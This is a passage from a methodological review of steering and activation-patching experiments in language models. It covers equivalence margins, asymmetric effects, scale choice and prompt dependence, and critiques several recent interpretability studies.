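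These recoveries are too rare to explain most weak steering results. At a rate of 3.8%, they would reduce the average effect by only 3.8% even if each one cancelled it completely. But McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so silent recoveries could be more common, and an instruction to get back on track raised the rate to 14.8%. A researcher can avoid the problem by scoring the steered and unsteered models on the same fixed text, so that neither can generate a correction.

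### Showing that an effect is negligible

A statistically insignificant effect is not enough to call a component a readout. The whole range of plausible values has to lie below the smallest effect of interest, and the standard way to check this is with two one-sided tests. If that smallest effect is 0.2 logits, one test has to reject effects of 0.2 or more, and the other has to reject effects of −0.2 or less. At the usual 5% level, both succeed when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2:

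| 90% interval, in logits | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.02 to 0.12 | Negligible |
| 0.03 to 0.12 | Negligible, although probably not zero |
| −0.3 to 0.4 | Undetermined |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Probably above zero, but possibly too small to matter |
| 0.25 to 0.45 | Large enough to matter |

The intervals from −0.02 to 0.12 and from −0.3 to 0.4 have the same midpoint, 0.05, but only the first supports a claim that the effect is negligible, because the second is five times as wide. Since an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, the second experiment would need about 25 times its current number of prompts to match the first.

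Very large experiments have the opposite problem, because they can distinguish even a trivial effect from zero. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, so it reports the narrowest margin that the data support. In the examples above, that margin would be 0.12 logits for the precise experiment and 0.4 for the imprecise one.

An equivalence margin shows how large an effect the data can exclude, but not whether an effect of that size would matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) makes this distinction for its own results and treats a result with a margin of ±0.427 as inconclusive. The choice of margin can also change the conclusion. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of model designs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the training loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03.

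Some studies base the margin on the precision of their measurements. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses ±0.03, twice a tolerance from its comparison of layers. For a component, a margin set as a share of the natural difference in behaviour is usually easier to justify, because the verdict is about how much the component matters. Even with that margin, the conclusion covers only the interventions and prompts tested, and a negligible average can hide strong effects on a few prompts.

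### Steering Pythia throughout training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tests whether directions that a probe can read gain influence as a model trains. Dose is the main difficulty in interpreting the study. It used six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between 1,000 and 143,000 training steps. Each model did four kinds of task, covering answer format, distracting cues, strong prior expectations and interference from related material, which gave 192 combinations of model, training point and task. Xun fixed the measurements and decision rules before collecting the main data.

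For each combination, Xun trained a linear probe for the target variable, scaled the probe's direction to length 1, and added it to the activations at the same site. Xun then measured the difference in logits between the correct token and the highest-scoring incorrect token. As a control, Xun added random directions of the same length at the same site.

After 1,000 training steps, the probes were already almost perfect, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the answer scores had an AUROC of 0.524 after 1,000 steps and reached 0.909 only at the end of training.

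Steering hardly affected the answers. With the four tasks combined, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random-direction average in 43 of Xun's 48 pairs of model and training step. Four of the other five effects were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one appeared in the largest model at step 8,000 and had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of 48 results should fall outside that range by chance, so these five are weak evidence of real effects.

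The experiment was also less sensitive in larger models. Xun defined a detection floor as the median size of the effects that random directions produced:

| Parameters | Detection floor, in logits |
|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.004 |
| 410 million | 0.006 |
| 1 billion | 0.006 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.012 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.029 |
| 12 billion | 0.033 |

The largest effect of a length-1 push in the study was 0.016 logits, about half the floor of the largest model. An effect of that size would be detectable in the smallest model but not in the largest. Xun calls the 43 results "null-equivalent", but checking that a result falls within two standard deviations of the random average is not an equivalence test. The effects still look small in absolute terms. If the random effects are roughly normal, a median size of 0.033 implies a standard deviation of about 0.05. A 90% interval around an effect of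 0.016 would then stay within ±0.1, well inside a margin of 0.2 logits.

The effect stayed flat at every strength tested in the 43 pairs, and random pushes of the same length did no better. Xun cites these results against the objection that the intervention was too weak. The study deliberately used the simplest possible intervention to test whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for steering. Xun accepts that trained interventions or changes to the weights might work.

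The reply does not settle the matter, because the paper gives no values for the other strengths. Readers therefore cannot compare them with the norm of the residual stream or with the strength at which the generated text breaks down. Liu's arithmetic neuron also had a flat response until the push was large enough. Matched random pushes don't help here, because every direction will look ineffective if the push is too small.

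Even the length-1 push changed in relative size during training. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so the push was about 26 times as large as the typical activation at the first measurement and less than half as large at the last. The models could also barely do the tasks early in training, so there was little behaviour to control.

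The probe direction may also have been a poor choice, since the best direction for reading a variable is often not the best for steering it. Xun's results support only the claim that a length-1 push along these probe directions has a negligible effect on the answers. They don't establish how much the variable itself influences the answers. Xun also repeated the experiment on two OLMo-2 models and found a weaker version of the same pattern, which counts as weak support under the study's own rules.

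### A weak push at a site that matters

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun first showed that the site could affect the behaviour, using a 25.7-million-parameter transformer trained on synthetic problems about cause and effect. On some problems, the model followed a misleading correlation even though a probe could find the causal structure in its activations. Removing the misleading evidence shifted the model's answers. Copying activations at the evidence tokens in middle layers from a corresponding run without the error reproduced 89% of that shift on average.

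Xun then tried to correct the answers with a single direction at the same site. For each problem, the direction was the difference between the average activation with and without the evidence. To score the result, Xun fitted a straight line to the model's answers as a function of the true causal effects. A perfect model would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, and the target for success was an intercept of at most 0.08:

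| Strength of the push | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.382 | 0.824 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.677 |
| 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.572 |

The intercept fell as the dose rose but stayed at more than three times the target. Calculating a separate direction for each problem instead of using one fixed direction made almost no difference. Xun concludes that linear pushes at this site have a limited effect, however well researchers have located the site.

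Judging by the slope, the push did even less to correct the model than the intercept suggests. At full strength, the slope and intercept both fell to about 69% of their original values. The push seems to have made all the answers smaller without making them follow the true causal effects more closely.

There is also little evidence for an upper limit. Xun says that the response levels off, but the experiment tested only two non-zero doses. The intercept fell by 0.071 over the first half of the range and by 0.047 over the second, so the response had slowed but not stopped.

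Copying and steering differed in more than strength. Copying restored a separate activation at each evidence token, while steering added one average vector and so lost any differences between tokens. Xun tested copying on 48 problems that met strict conditions, out of 608, and steering on a set of 50 with a different measure of success. The results still count against calling the site a readout, because changing its full activation had a large effect on the answers. The weak effect of steering more likely reflects the direction or strength of the added vector.

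## When the effect is stronger in one direction than the other

A component that works in only one direction will look weak to a researcher who averages over both directions. If pushing the component up adds 2 logits and pushing it down changes nothing, the average effect is 1 logit, which is wrong for both directions.

"Asymmetric" can refer to any of three comparisons: raising a component versus lowering it by the same amount on the same prompt, adding it to prompts where it is absent versus removing it from prompts where it is present, or patching from prompt A into prompt B versus from B into A. The same component can be asymmetric on one comparison and symmetric on another.

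In the film-review example, suppose that a component v is 1 on favourable reviews and 0 on unfavourable ones, and that the log-odds of "yes" are

y = 4·max(0, v) − 2

On an unfavourable review, raising v by 1 adds 4 and lowering it by 1 changes nothing, as with the toy component r when it started at zero. But adding v to an unfavourable review and removing it from a favourable one have equal and opposite effects, +4 and −4. If a duplicate component w does the same job, so that y = 4·max(0, v, w) − 2, adding v still has an effect of +4, but removing it has no effect because w still does the job. Patching v alone would have the same effects as adding or removing it here, since its natural values are 0 and 1. Patching a whole activation might not, because the copy includes everything else that differs between the two runs.

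Some causes of an asymmetry lie in the model's computation, and others in the experiment:

| Possible cause | How it produces an asymmetry | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint near a limit | A probability of 95% can fall a long way but rise by only 5 points | Use log-odds, and include prompts with a baseline near 50% |
| Threshold or rectifier | Later layers respond only above some value of the component | Repeat both pushes from several starting values |
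| Text collapse on one side | One push breaks the output before it changes the behaviour | Score coherence separately for each sign |
| Unequal doses | Equal pushes go different distances beyond the component's natural range | Record the starting value and the natural range |
| Necessary but not sufficient, or the reverse | The behaviour also needs other components, or other components can produce it alone | Change the component together with the others |

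Simple arithmetic also helps to separate control from disturbance. Let y₀ be the endpoint without a push, and y₊ and y₋ its values after equal pushes up and down. Then

signed part = (y₊ − y₋) / 2

unsigned part = (y₊ + y₋) / 2 − y₀

The effect can be split into a signed part, which reverses when the push reverses, and an unsigned part, which is the same for both pushes. Control requires a signed part, while a general disturbance would produce an unsigned one. In *Representation Without Control*, pushes in both directions raised the wagers by similar amounts, so the signed part was close to zero.

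Repeating the test at half the dose helps distinguish a smooth response from a threshold. If the endpoint is a smooth function of the component, halving a small dose roughly halves the signed part but cuts the unsigned part to about a quarter, so the effect becomes more symmetric. If there is a threshold exactly at the starting value, both parts halve and the asymmetry remains.

### One refund on three scales

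The refund example in *Echoes of Deeds* shows that how asymmetric an effect looks can depend on the scale. Llama-3.1-8B had to decide whether to return all, half or none of €30 that a company had credited by mistake. An upward push raised the probability of returning everything from 71.9% to 92.0%, and an equal downward push lowered it to 53.8%. The two shifts are similar in percentage points, but in log-odds the upward shift (from 0.94 to 2.44) is almost twice the downward one (from 0.94 to 0.15).

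| Scale | Upward push | Downward push | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +20.1 | −18.1 | 1.1 |
| Log-odds | +1.50 | −0.79 | 1.9 |
| Share of the distance to 100% or 0% | 72% | 25% | 2.8 |

The two pushes moved the probability by almost the same number of percentage points, but the upward push had nearly twice the effect in log-odds. This is because a given change in log-odds moves a probability less as it approaches 100%. A downward push as strong in log-odds as the upward one would have lowered the probability to about 36%.

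Measuring a different option can even reverse the asymmetry. The probability of keeping all the money was 5.5% without steering, 16.1% after the downward push and 0.4% after the upward push. The downward push therefore had about twice the effect of the upward one in percentage points (10.6 against 5.1), but less than half the effect in log-odds (1.2 against 2.7).

Log-odds are usually the better scale for questions about mechanism, because a transformer adds up contributions to its scores and converts them into probabilities only at the end. Percentage points may matter more to someone deploying the model. A claim of asymmetry is hard to interpret without the scale and the baseline.

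Averaging over prompts can hide a symmetric effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering multiplied the odds of the moral option by 12.1 in one direction and divided them by 11.2 in the other. But the average probability rose by only 0.8 percentage points and fell by 2.6, probably because the model was already close to certain on many prompts. At a probability of 99.9%, for example, dividing the odds by 11.2 lowers the probability only to 98.9%.

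*Echoes of Deeds* also chose a steering strength for each of its eight models. At those strengths, the upward push moved the average probability more than the downward push did in three models and less in five. The largest gap was in Gemma 2 2B, where the upward push raised the average by 22.4 points and the downward push lowered it by 11.1. However, the 95% intervals for the sizes of the two effects overlap in every model, so these figures alone do not establish an asymmetry. A direct test would compute a confidence interval for the difference in size between the two effects on the same prompts.

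The study was also unlikely to find a strongly one-directional component, because it kept only directions that moved the choice as intended with both signs on its validation prompts. Its results therefore show that two-way directions exist, but not how common they are.

Collapse can be hard to notice when a model answers with a single letter. *Echoes of Deeds* rotated the letters among the three options, so a model that always returned the same letter would choose each option a third of the time. If the baseline rate was above 33%, this drop would look like successful downward steering. The study therefore checked whether one letter had become too common. Llama 3.2 3B failed this check when steered downward at the strength chosen for it.

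### Correct answers that are easy to disrupt

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) found a much larger asymmetry when patching between correct and false answers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Akarlar sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts, and 27 of the prompts produced at least two correct and two false answers. For example, the model continued "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with either Naypyidaw, the correct answer, or Yangon.

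Correct and false runs start from identical activations and separate only when the model samples different words. Just after the first generated token, Akarlar copied the activation at the latest position from a false run into a correct one, and vice versa, one layer at a time. Each layer had 24 trials per direction, 3 on each of 8 prompts.

| Patch | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
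| False run into correct run, giving a false answer | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Correct run into false run, giving a correct answer | 33.3% | 16.0% |

Akarlar concludes that a false answer is a stable state, easy to enter and hard to leave. This conclusion needs a baseline for false answers, which the experiment lacks. Resampling the prompts without a patch gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time, but that is a baseline only for correction. In the original samples, the 27 prompts gave false answers 55% of the time and correct ones 32%, so a patch that merely disturbed a correct run could often lead to a false answer.

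If 55% were the right baseline, the average patch would have raised the log-odds of a false answer by 0.58, compared with 0.50 for a correct answer, and the asymmetry would almost disappear. This estimate is rough because a correct run has already produced its first token, so its chance of ending in a false answer may be well below 55%. But the low correct rate after resampling suggests that the eight patched prompts were more prone to false answers than the full set. A proper control would patch correct runs with activations from other correct runs. Akarlar ran the equivalent control only on false runs, where it gave correct answers 12.5% of the time.

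The result in the last layer adds to the doubt. A patch there can directly affect only the choice of the next token, but 79.2% of the correct runs patched there ended in a false answer, more than the average over all layers. Either that one token often decided the answer, or many of those runs would have ended in a false answer without the patch.

The samples are also too small for the peak values to be reliable. Correction rates for patches at layer 20 just after the first token range from 12.5% to 33.3% across different parts of the study. The 87.5% rate for false answers fell to 58.3% when Akarlar repeated the same patch. Akarlar describes the best-layer figures as exploratory.

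Akarlar also patched four successive tokens instead of one, and the longer patches worked better in both directions. They raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3% and the rate of false answers from 58.3% to 75.0%, so the increase in corrections doesn't by itself suggest that leaving a false answer takes sustained intervention.

Even if the asymmetry remains when measured against a proper baseline, it may arise without a stable false state. The patched activation may be necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient. Patching several layers together would help test this.

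### Approvals that flip and denials that do not

Starting points also complicate a mortgage experiment in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White people. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% of those with White-associated names, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs.

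The activations differed more clearly. Tripathy and Buckmann averaged the difference between the two versions at the final token and added multiples of it, in either direction, to the activations for 100 pairs. A direction that controlled the decision both ways would make denial more likely when pushed towards Black-associated names, and approval more likely when pushed towards White-associated names. It would therefore produce new decisions in only two of the four tests:

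| Original decision | Applications | Push towards | Expected under two-way control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated name, approved | 32 | Black-associated names | Denial | Almost all flipped |
| Black-associated name, approved | 31 | White-associated names | No change | Few flipped |
| White-associated name, denied | 68 | Black-associated names | No change | Few flipped |
| Black-associated name, denied | 69 | White-associated names | Approval | Few flipped |

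The strong result came from layers 18 to 24, with a push 40 times the average difference. Tripathy and Buckmann infer that the model has learned to suppress the racial information in one direction only. But two of the weak results are to be expected if control works in both directions. They are still useful as comparisons, because approvals that remained approvals after an equally large push towards White-associated names show that not every push causes a denial.

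The evidence for an asymmetry therefore rests on the 69 denials, which may have been further from the decision boundary. The model chooses between approval and denial by whichever has the higher score, and the margin is the difference between the two scores. Suppose that approval leads by 2 logits in the approved cases and trails by 5 in the denied ones. Steering that moved the margin by 3 logits in either direction would flip every approval and no denials, even though it moved the margin equally both ways. Tripathy and Buckmann measured the margin in unsteered applications but reported the effect of steering as the share of decisions that flipped. Measuring how far steering moves the margin in each direction would show whether the effect is asymmetric, as would comparing flip rates for approvals and denials whose unsteered margins are equally close to zero.

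The placebo test used average differences between names from the same racial group, and these flipped far fewer approvals. But the placebo vectors were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same numbers produced smaller interventions. The same problem affects the finding that the difference vector from layer 46 worked better at layer 24 than layer 24's own vector, because the average difference vector is longer in later layers.

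The largest pushes, at 40 times the average difference, may also have damaged the model's output. At layer 24 that difference was about 1% as long as the activation, so the largest push was about 40% as long. In Liu's experiments with the smaller Gemma-3-4B, text collapsed at an average of 31%. Tripathy and Buckmann forced the model to choose between two letters, so it would return a decision even if it could no longer write. But they also recorded the two letters' combined probability, which fell below 50% at the sensitive layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and they discounted the flips there.

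The pattern reversed in Qwen2.5-14B, where steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names. Which way the asymmetry runs therefore depends on the model, so the Gemma result cannot support a general claim about how models trained to be fair suppress bias. The Gemma result does suggest that this direction is more than a readout in that model, at least for large pushes towards denial.

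### A model that broke on one side

Text collapse limited the evidence more severely in Cadile's (2025) *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, which defined empathy as willingness to interrupt a task to help someone in distress. Cadile took the difference between average activations on empathetic and task-focused texts, scaled it to length 1, and added multiples of it to the activations of three models. The test covered three scenarios, with five samples per condition.

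Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers tuned to remove safety restrictions, followed positive steering in 94.4% of cases. Under negative steering, it produced empty answers, code-like fragments, or the word "move" over and over. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini stayed almost entirely coherent in both directions, with success rates of 65.3% and 61.7%. Cadile suggests that safety training may make a model more robust to steering, but adds that architecture may also matter and that the idea needs testing on more models.

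The success rates are not directly comparable because those for Qwen and Phi-3 include both positive and negative steering. It is also unclear whether Dolphin's rate covers only positive steering, as Cadile states, because one of the rates behind it is 83.3%. Three positive strengths with five samples each give 15 outputs, and no whole number of successes out of 15 produces that rate. All six non-zero strengths give 30 outputs, of which 25 successes would produce it. In that case, some broken outputs from negative steering may have been counted as successes.

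Pooling the two signs can hide an asymmetry completely. In a scenario about suicide, Qwen and Phi-3 both had success rates of 50%. A direction that always worked with one sign and never with the other would also score 50%.

The pushes were also far larger for Dolphin relative to the natural difference between empathetic and task-focused texts:

| Model and layer | Natural difference | Size of pushes tested | Pushes as multiples of the natural difference |
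|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 16 | 12.34 | 3 to 20 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Phi-3-mini, layer 12 | 5.20 | 1 to 20 | 0.2 to 3.8 |
| Dolphin, layer 12 | 0.99 | 3 to 10 | 3.0 to 10.1 |

On this measure, the weakest push at layer 12 in Dolphin was almost twice as strong as the strongest push at layer 16 in Qwen, so the collapse is poor evidence that Dolphin is the more fragile model.

Dose alone cannot explain why the negative pushes failed, since the positive pushes were equally large. Dolphin's activations may already have been near the task-focused end of their range, so a negative push took them outside it sooner. There was also less empathy to remove, since Dolphin and Phi-3 had baseline empathy scores between 0.0 and 0.4, compared with 0.2 to 1.0 for Qwen. Broken output doesn't show whether a gentler push would reduce empathy, so the effect in the negative direction remains undetermined.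 Pushes of about 0.2 to 1.6 would match the range tested in Qwen.

### Nearly equal effects in speech models

Peng and Nuchged (2026) report the clearest balanced result in *Represented but Ignored*. They studied prosody (the rhythm, pitch and loudness of speech) in four language models that accept audio. Each pair of recordings had the same words spoken in different ways, such as happily and sadly. They copied the activation at the answer position from one recording to the other and measured the log-odds of the two emotion words.

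In Qwen2.5-Omni, patching shifted the log-odds by +0.9 and −0.9 for happy against sad, and by +1.3 and −1.3 for angry against neutral. In Phi-4, the shifts were +0.5 and −0.6 for happy against sad, and +0.5 and −0.4 for angry against neutral. The other two models had larger shifts, between 3.3 and 5.2 in magnitude. All sixteen shifts had the predicted sign.

The design removes several causes of asymmetry. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and both directions use natural activations from matched recordings. But some of the balance may follow from the choice of layer. If a patch replaces everything that determines the answer, the patched run must give the donor's result:

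effect of A into B = y_A − y_B

effect of B into A = y_B − y_A

At the last layer, the activation at the answer position completely determines the next-token scores, so patching in the two directions has equal and opposite effects whatever the model has computed. Peng and Nuchged patched the layer where a lens could best read the emotion. When they tested all four emotions in these recordings, that was the last of 32 layers in one model and within four layers of the end in the others. Symmetry so late in a model is weak evidence about how earlier layers use prosody. An asymmetry from an earlier patch would be more informative because it would mean the effect depends on the activations left in place.

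Accuracy can differ between two classes even when an intervention shifts their log-odds by equal amounts. Peng and Nuchged also added the average difference between angry and neutral recordings in Qwen2.5-Omni, which raised the share of angry recordings the model identified correctly from 36.6% to 100%. Strong pushes of this kind also moved some recordings of the opposite class across the decision boundary, so the intervention made one answer more likely without restoring the model's ability to distinguish the two.

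### What an asymmetry establishes about a component's role

An effect in one direction rules out a pure readout if it is large enough to matter and clearly exceeds the effect of matched controls. To call the component a one-directional partial controller, the researcher also has to show that intervening in the other direction has a negligible effect. In that test, the output must be coherent, and both the component and the measured outcome must start at values that leave them room to change. If any of these conditions isn't met, the effect in the other direction is undetermined.

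An asymmetry under steering also does not show that the behaviour is naturally asymmetric. In *Echoes of Deeds*, describing the character's past good conduct raised Llama-3.1-8B's average probability of the moral choice by 4.1 points, while describing past bad conduct lowered it by only 1.0 point, which was not distinguishable from zero. Steering at the strength chosen for the model had the opposite pattern, raising the probability by 7.0 points and lowering it by 12.1.

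The direction came from the difference between good and neutral histories. Subtracting it moves the activation away from where a good history would put it, but not necessarily to where a bad one would. To test whether the model treats bad conduct as the reverse of good conduct, a researcher would have to build a second direction from bad and neutral histories and compare the effects of the two.

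## When the effect depends on the prompt

Averaging over prompts, like averaging over directions, can hide differences in the effect. Suppose a model never normally answers English questions in Chinese, but pushing a neuron makes it do so 30% of the time, averaged over prompts. The neuron might have a moderate effect everywhere, with the push working 30% of the time on every prompt. Or it might have a strong effect that depends on something in the prompt, with the push working 90% of the time on a third of the prompts and never on the others.

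Sampling one answer per prompt cannot distinguish the two cases, because about 30% of the answers will change in both. Sampling ten answers per prompt makes the difference obvious, as the expected results for 30 prompts show:

| | 0.3 on every prompt | 0.9 on a third of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Prompts that change, one sample each | About 9 | About 9 |
| Prompts that never change in ten samples | About 1 | 20 |
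| Standard deviation of the measured effects, ten samples each | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Measured effects vary more than true ones, because

variance of measured effects = variance of true effects + sampling variance

If the true effect is 0.3 on every prompt, sampling ten times per prompt still produces a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.14 in the measured effects. Many prompts will show effects of 0.1 or 0.5, and it would be easy to invent reasons for the differences. Only variation beyond this level is evidence that the effect depends on the prompt.

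Log-odds avoid sampling noise, because the model gives the same log-odds for the same prompt every time. But a difference in log-odds between two prompts may still come from incidental wording, so it needs to recur on other prompts of the same kind.

### Prompts that invite or oppose the behaviour

A test of prompt dependence needs prompts that encourage the behaviour, prompts that discourage it, and neutral prompts. Each kind needs several wordings, so that an effect of one wording isn't mistaken for an effect of the whole kind. The researcher should report the result for every prompt, with and without the intervention.

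The wordings should also vary the form of the answer. Otherwise, an effect tied to one answer label, like the one Shih and colleagues found, could look like an effect on the task.

Neutral and opposing prompts test different abilities. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) distinguishes inducing a task when the prompt leaves it open from overriding a task the prompt specifies. Quirke's method recovered known function vectors when the prompt left the task open. To test overriding, Quirke trained three small transformers to add and subtract, and found a compact state that could override the requested operation in only one of them. A component that works on neutral prompts but fails on opposing ones may therefore have a real effect that is too weak to override an explicit request.

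The choice of scale can also create an apparent dependence on the prompt. Suppose that a push adds exactly 3 to the log-odds of the behaviour on every prompt:

| Prompt | Log-odds before | Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting | −1 | 27% | 88% | +61 |
| Neutral | −3 | 5% | 50% | +45 |
| Opposing | −6 | 0.2% | 5% | +4.5 |

Judged by percentage points, the component barely works on opposing prompts. Judged by log-odds, it works equally well on all three.

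### How much steering varies between inputs

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or adopting a persona. They used the same 50 prompts throughout and generated 1.4 million responses. They excluded any combination where the concept appeared without steering, since a success there would not show that steering had worked.

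As the dose rose, the success rate first increased and then fell. The range of doses that worked differed greatly between concepts and, less so, between prompts. A single fixed dose can therefore succeed on one prompt and fail on another, even if both have a dose that works. When an intervention seems to fail on one kind of prompt, it needs to be tested on that kind at a range of doses.

Some of this variation is predictable. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on measurements from the first few generated tokens to predict whether a push would be too weak, successful or too strong. Its macro-F1 was about 0.7 on concepts it had not seen. However, it was most reliable at predicting pushes that were too strong, which can be done without explaining why one prompt responds better than another.

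Steering can even push the output the wrong way on some inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. For each set, they built a mean-difference direction, added it to the activations of Llama-2-7B-chat, and measured how much the target answer's logit lead changed on 500 new questions. Averaged over all the sets, the lead grew, but it fell on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the set.

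These shares include every decrease, however small. A push unrelated to the target behaviour would probably lower the lead on about half of the questions, so a share of 50% means the direction of the effect is no evidence of control. At 3%, the direction hardly depends on the question.

Steering worked better when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions and when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also finds that steering is more effective when activations are better separated, across several model families and after controlling for major confounders. Braun (2026) concludes in a thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that a single straight direction is too simple to represent some behaviours.

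If so, a failure on one prompt may mean that the direction was wrong for that prompt, even though the underlying variable matters there. But these measures mainly explain why some *sets* of questions are easier to steer than others. They explain less about why two questions in the same set respond in opposite ways. The evidence from Braun and colleagues also covers only one model and one answer format.

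### Two neurons that override the prompt

Liu varied the prompts for the two neurons that switch addition to multiplication and English to Chinese:

| Prompt | Arithmetic neuron | Language neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | Examples that suggest addition | An instruction to answer in English |
| Neutral | A plain arithmetic question | A plain English question |
| Inviting | Examples that suggest multiplication | An English question about a Chinese topic |

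Pushing either neuron produced the target behaviour on every opposing and neutral prompt, and pushing the language neuron also produced it on every inviting prompt. For each of the two, Liu also pushed seven random neurons at doses matched relative to the residual stream. The behaviour never appeared under any condition with these random neurons, or in the model without a push.

The exception was the arithmetic neuron with examples of multiplication, where the score fell. The scorer accepted only answers that matched the product and not the sum. Liu read the outputs and found that the model had stayed with multiplication on all twelve prompts, but had written long explanations or repeated the examples, which the scorer did not accept. This explanation is plausible, although Liu read the outputs after the score had dropped. The scoring problem affects only the condition that should be easiest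 for the neuron, so the results on opposing prompts do not depend on this explanation.

The opposing prompts were not equally strong for the two neurons. Examples of addition only reinforce what the model would do anyway, so they add little resistance. The instruction to answer in English is a better test because the model had to violate an explicit request. The inviting prompts were also weak, since none of them produced the target behaviour without a push.

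The samples are also small. Twelve successes on twelve prompts are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Finding no effect in seven random neurons is compatible with up to about 41% of such neurons having it, although the ten random neurons in the earlier test make a figure that high unlikely. The results are still good evidence that these effects do not depend on a helpful prompt. But they concern only the range of prompts on which the effects occur, and neither neuron meets the definition of a controller, because each works in only one direction.

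### A sorting effect that many neurons produced

Liu also looked for a neuron that would make a model sort numbers from largest to smallest when the prompt asked for smallest to largest. In a scan of 1,200 neurons, the best success rate was 0.17, or two of twelve lists. These were the only two lists that began with their largest number, and many different neurons reversed them, which showed that the low success rate was not the effect of a weak controller.

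A follow-up experiment varied the order of the lists:

| List | Rate of descending output under a push |
|---|---|
| Begins with its largest number | 0.17 |
| Does not begin with its largest number | 0.03 |
| Has its largest number second | 0.01 |
| Begins with its smallest number | 0 |

Without a push, the rate was zero for every kind of list. Liu also reports that no neuron produced descending output on lists that did not begin with their largest number (0 of 12). This is hard to reconcile with the 0.03 unless the two figures use different criteria. Either way, the push rarely reversed those lists and more often scrambled them, disrupting up to 62% of the outputs.

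Starting with the largest number was not enough by itself, because neurons differed in how much they amplified the effect. The amplification index ranged from 0 to 0.83, and one random neuron scored 0.25.

Liu calls the pattern "prompt-affordance amplification". The prompt makes a particular response easy, and a disturbance makes that response more common. Liu places this between a sparse controller and no effect. Pushing a sparse controller produces the behaviour whatever the prompt suggests, while pushing other neurons does not. In the sorting task, the pushes changed the output, but whether they reversed a list depended on the list, and pushing any of many neurons could reverse one.

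The pattern might be a by-product of scrambling. If a push scrambles the output but leaves the first number in place, the output can be descending only when that number is the largest. In a list of four numbers that starts with the largest, a random order of the other three would be descending one time in six, or about 0.17. The rate would be zero for lists that start with their smallest number, and near zero when the largest number is second. But chance would not easily explain a neuron with an index of 0.83, so some neurons may do more than scramble.

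### What four behaviours can support

Arithmetic and language each had a controlling neuron, but the other two behaviours in this comparison, sorting and output format, did not. For output format, the goal was to find a neuron that would turn a prose answer into JSON, a structured data format. None of the 1,200 neurons tested in eight layers of a Llama model did so. A broader search scored 57,344 neurons by how strongly they promoted an opening bracket, then generated text with the 24 highest-scoring neurons in each layer. Some made the model start with a bracket, but the best of them produced valid JSON on only a quarter of the prompts. Asking for JSON in the prompt produced it six times out of six, so the test could detect JSON when it appeared.

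The scan of 1,200 neurons covered only about 0.3% of the MLP neurons in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Both searches would also miss a format controller spread over many neurons, as Liu acknowledges. Liu describes the taxonomy as a working map of the cases measured and does not claim it is complete. The intermediate category has only one example, from sorting.

Liu's choice of neurons also makes the contrast look sharper. The arithmetic and language neurons were already known to work, whereas the sorting neurons came from a broad scan that found no strong candidate. A component chosen because it works will usually look more specific and reliable than the best result of an unsuccessful search, so a fair comparison would select components the same way for every behaviour.

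### Interaction between a component and its context

An effect that appears only in some contexts is an *interaction*. With a component a and a property b of the prompt, the simplest measure is

interaction = effect of changing a when b is present − effect of changing a when b is absent

With x = 1, pushing the toy component r up by 2 raised the log-odds by 0.8 when z = 1 and did not change them when z = 0, so the interaction is 0.8. An additive component would have an interaction of zero.

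Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, goes further by dividing up the causal power of several variables. The power of a variable is the largest change in the average output that setting it can produce. For two variables, the parts are

redundant = min(power of a, power of b)

unique to a = power of a − redundant

unique to b = power of b − redundant

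synergistic = power of a and b together − max(power of a, power of b)

Setting either variable alone gives the redundant power, but the synergistic power requires setting both. The four parts add up to the power of the pair.

Take an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when a and b are both 1. Suppose that each is 1 with probability p, independently of the other. Setting a to 0 makes the output 0, and setting a to 1 makes it 1 whenever b is 1, so the power of a is p. The power of b is also p, and setting both gives complete control, a power of 1:

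| How often a and b are each 1 (p) | Power of a alone | Redundant | Unique to either | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

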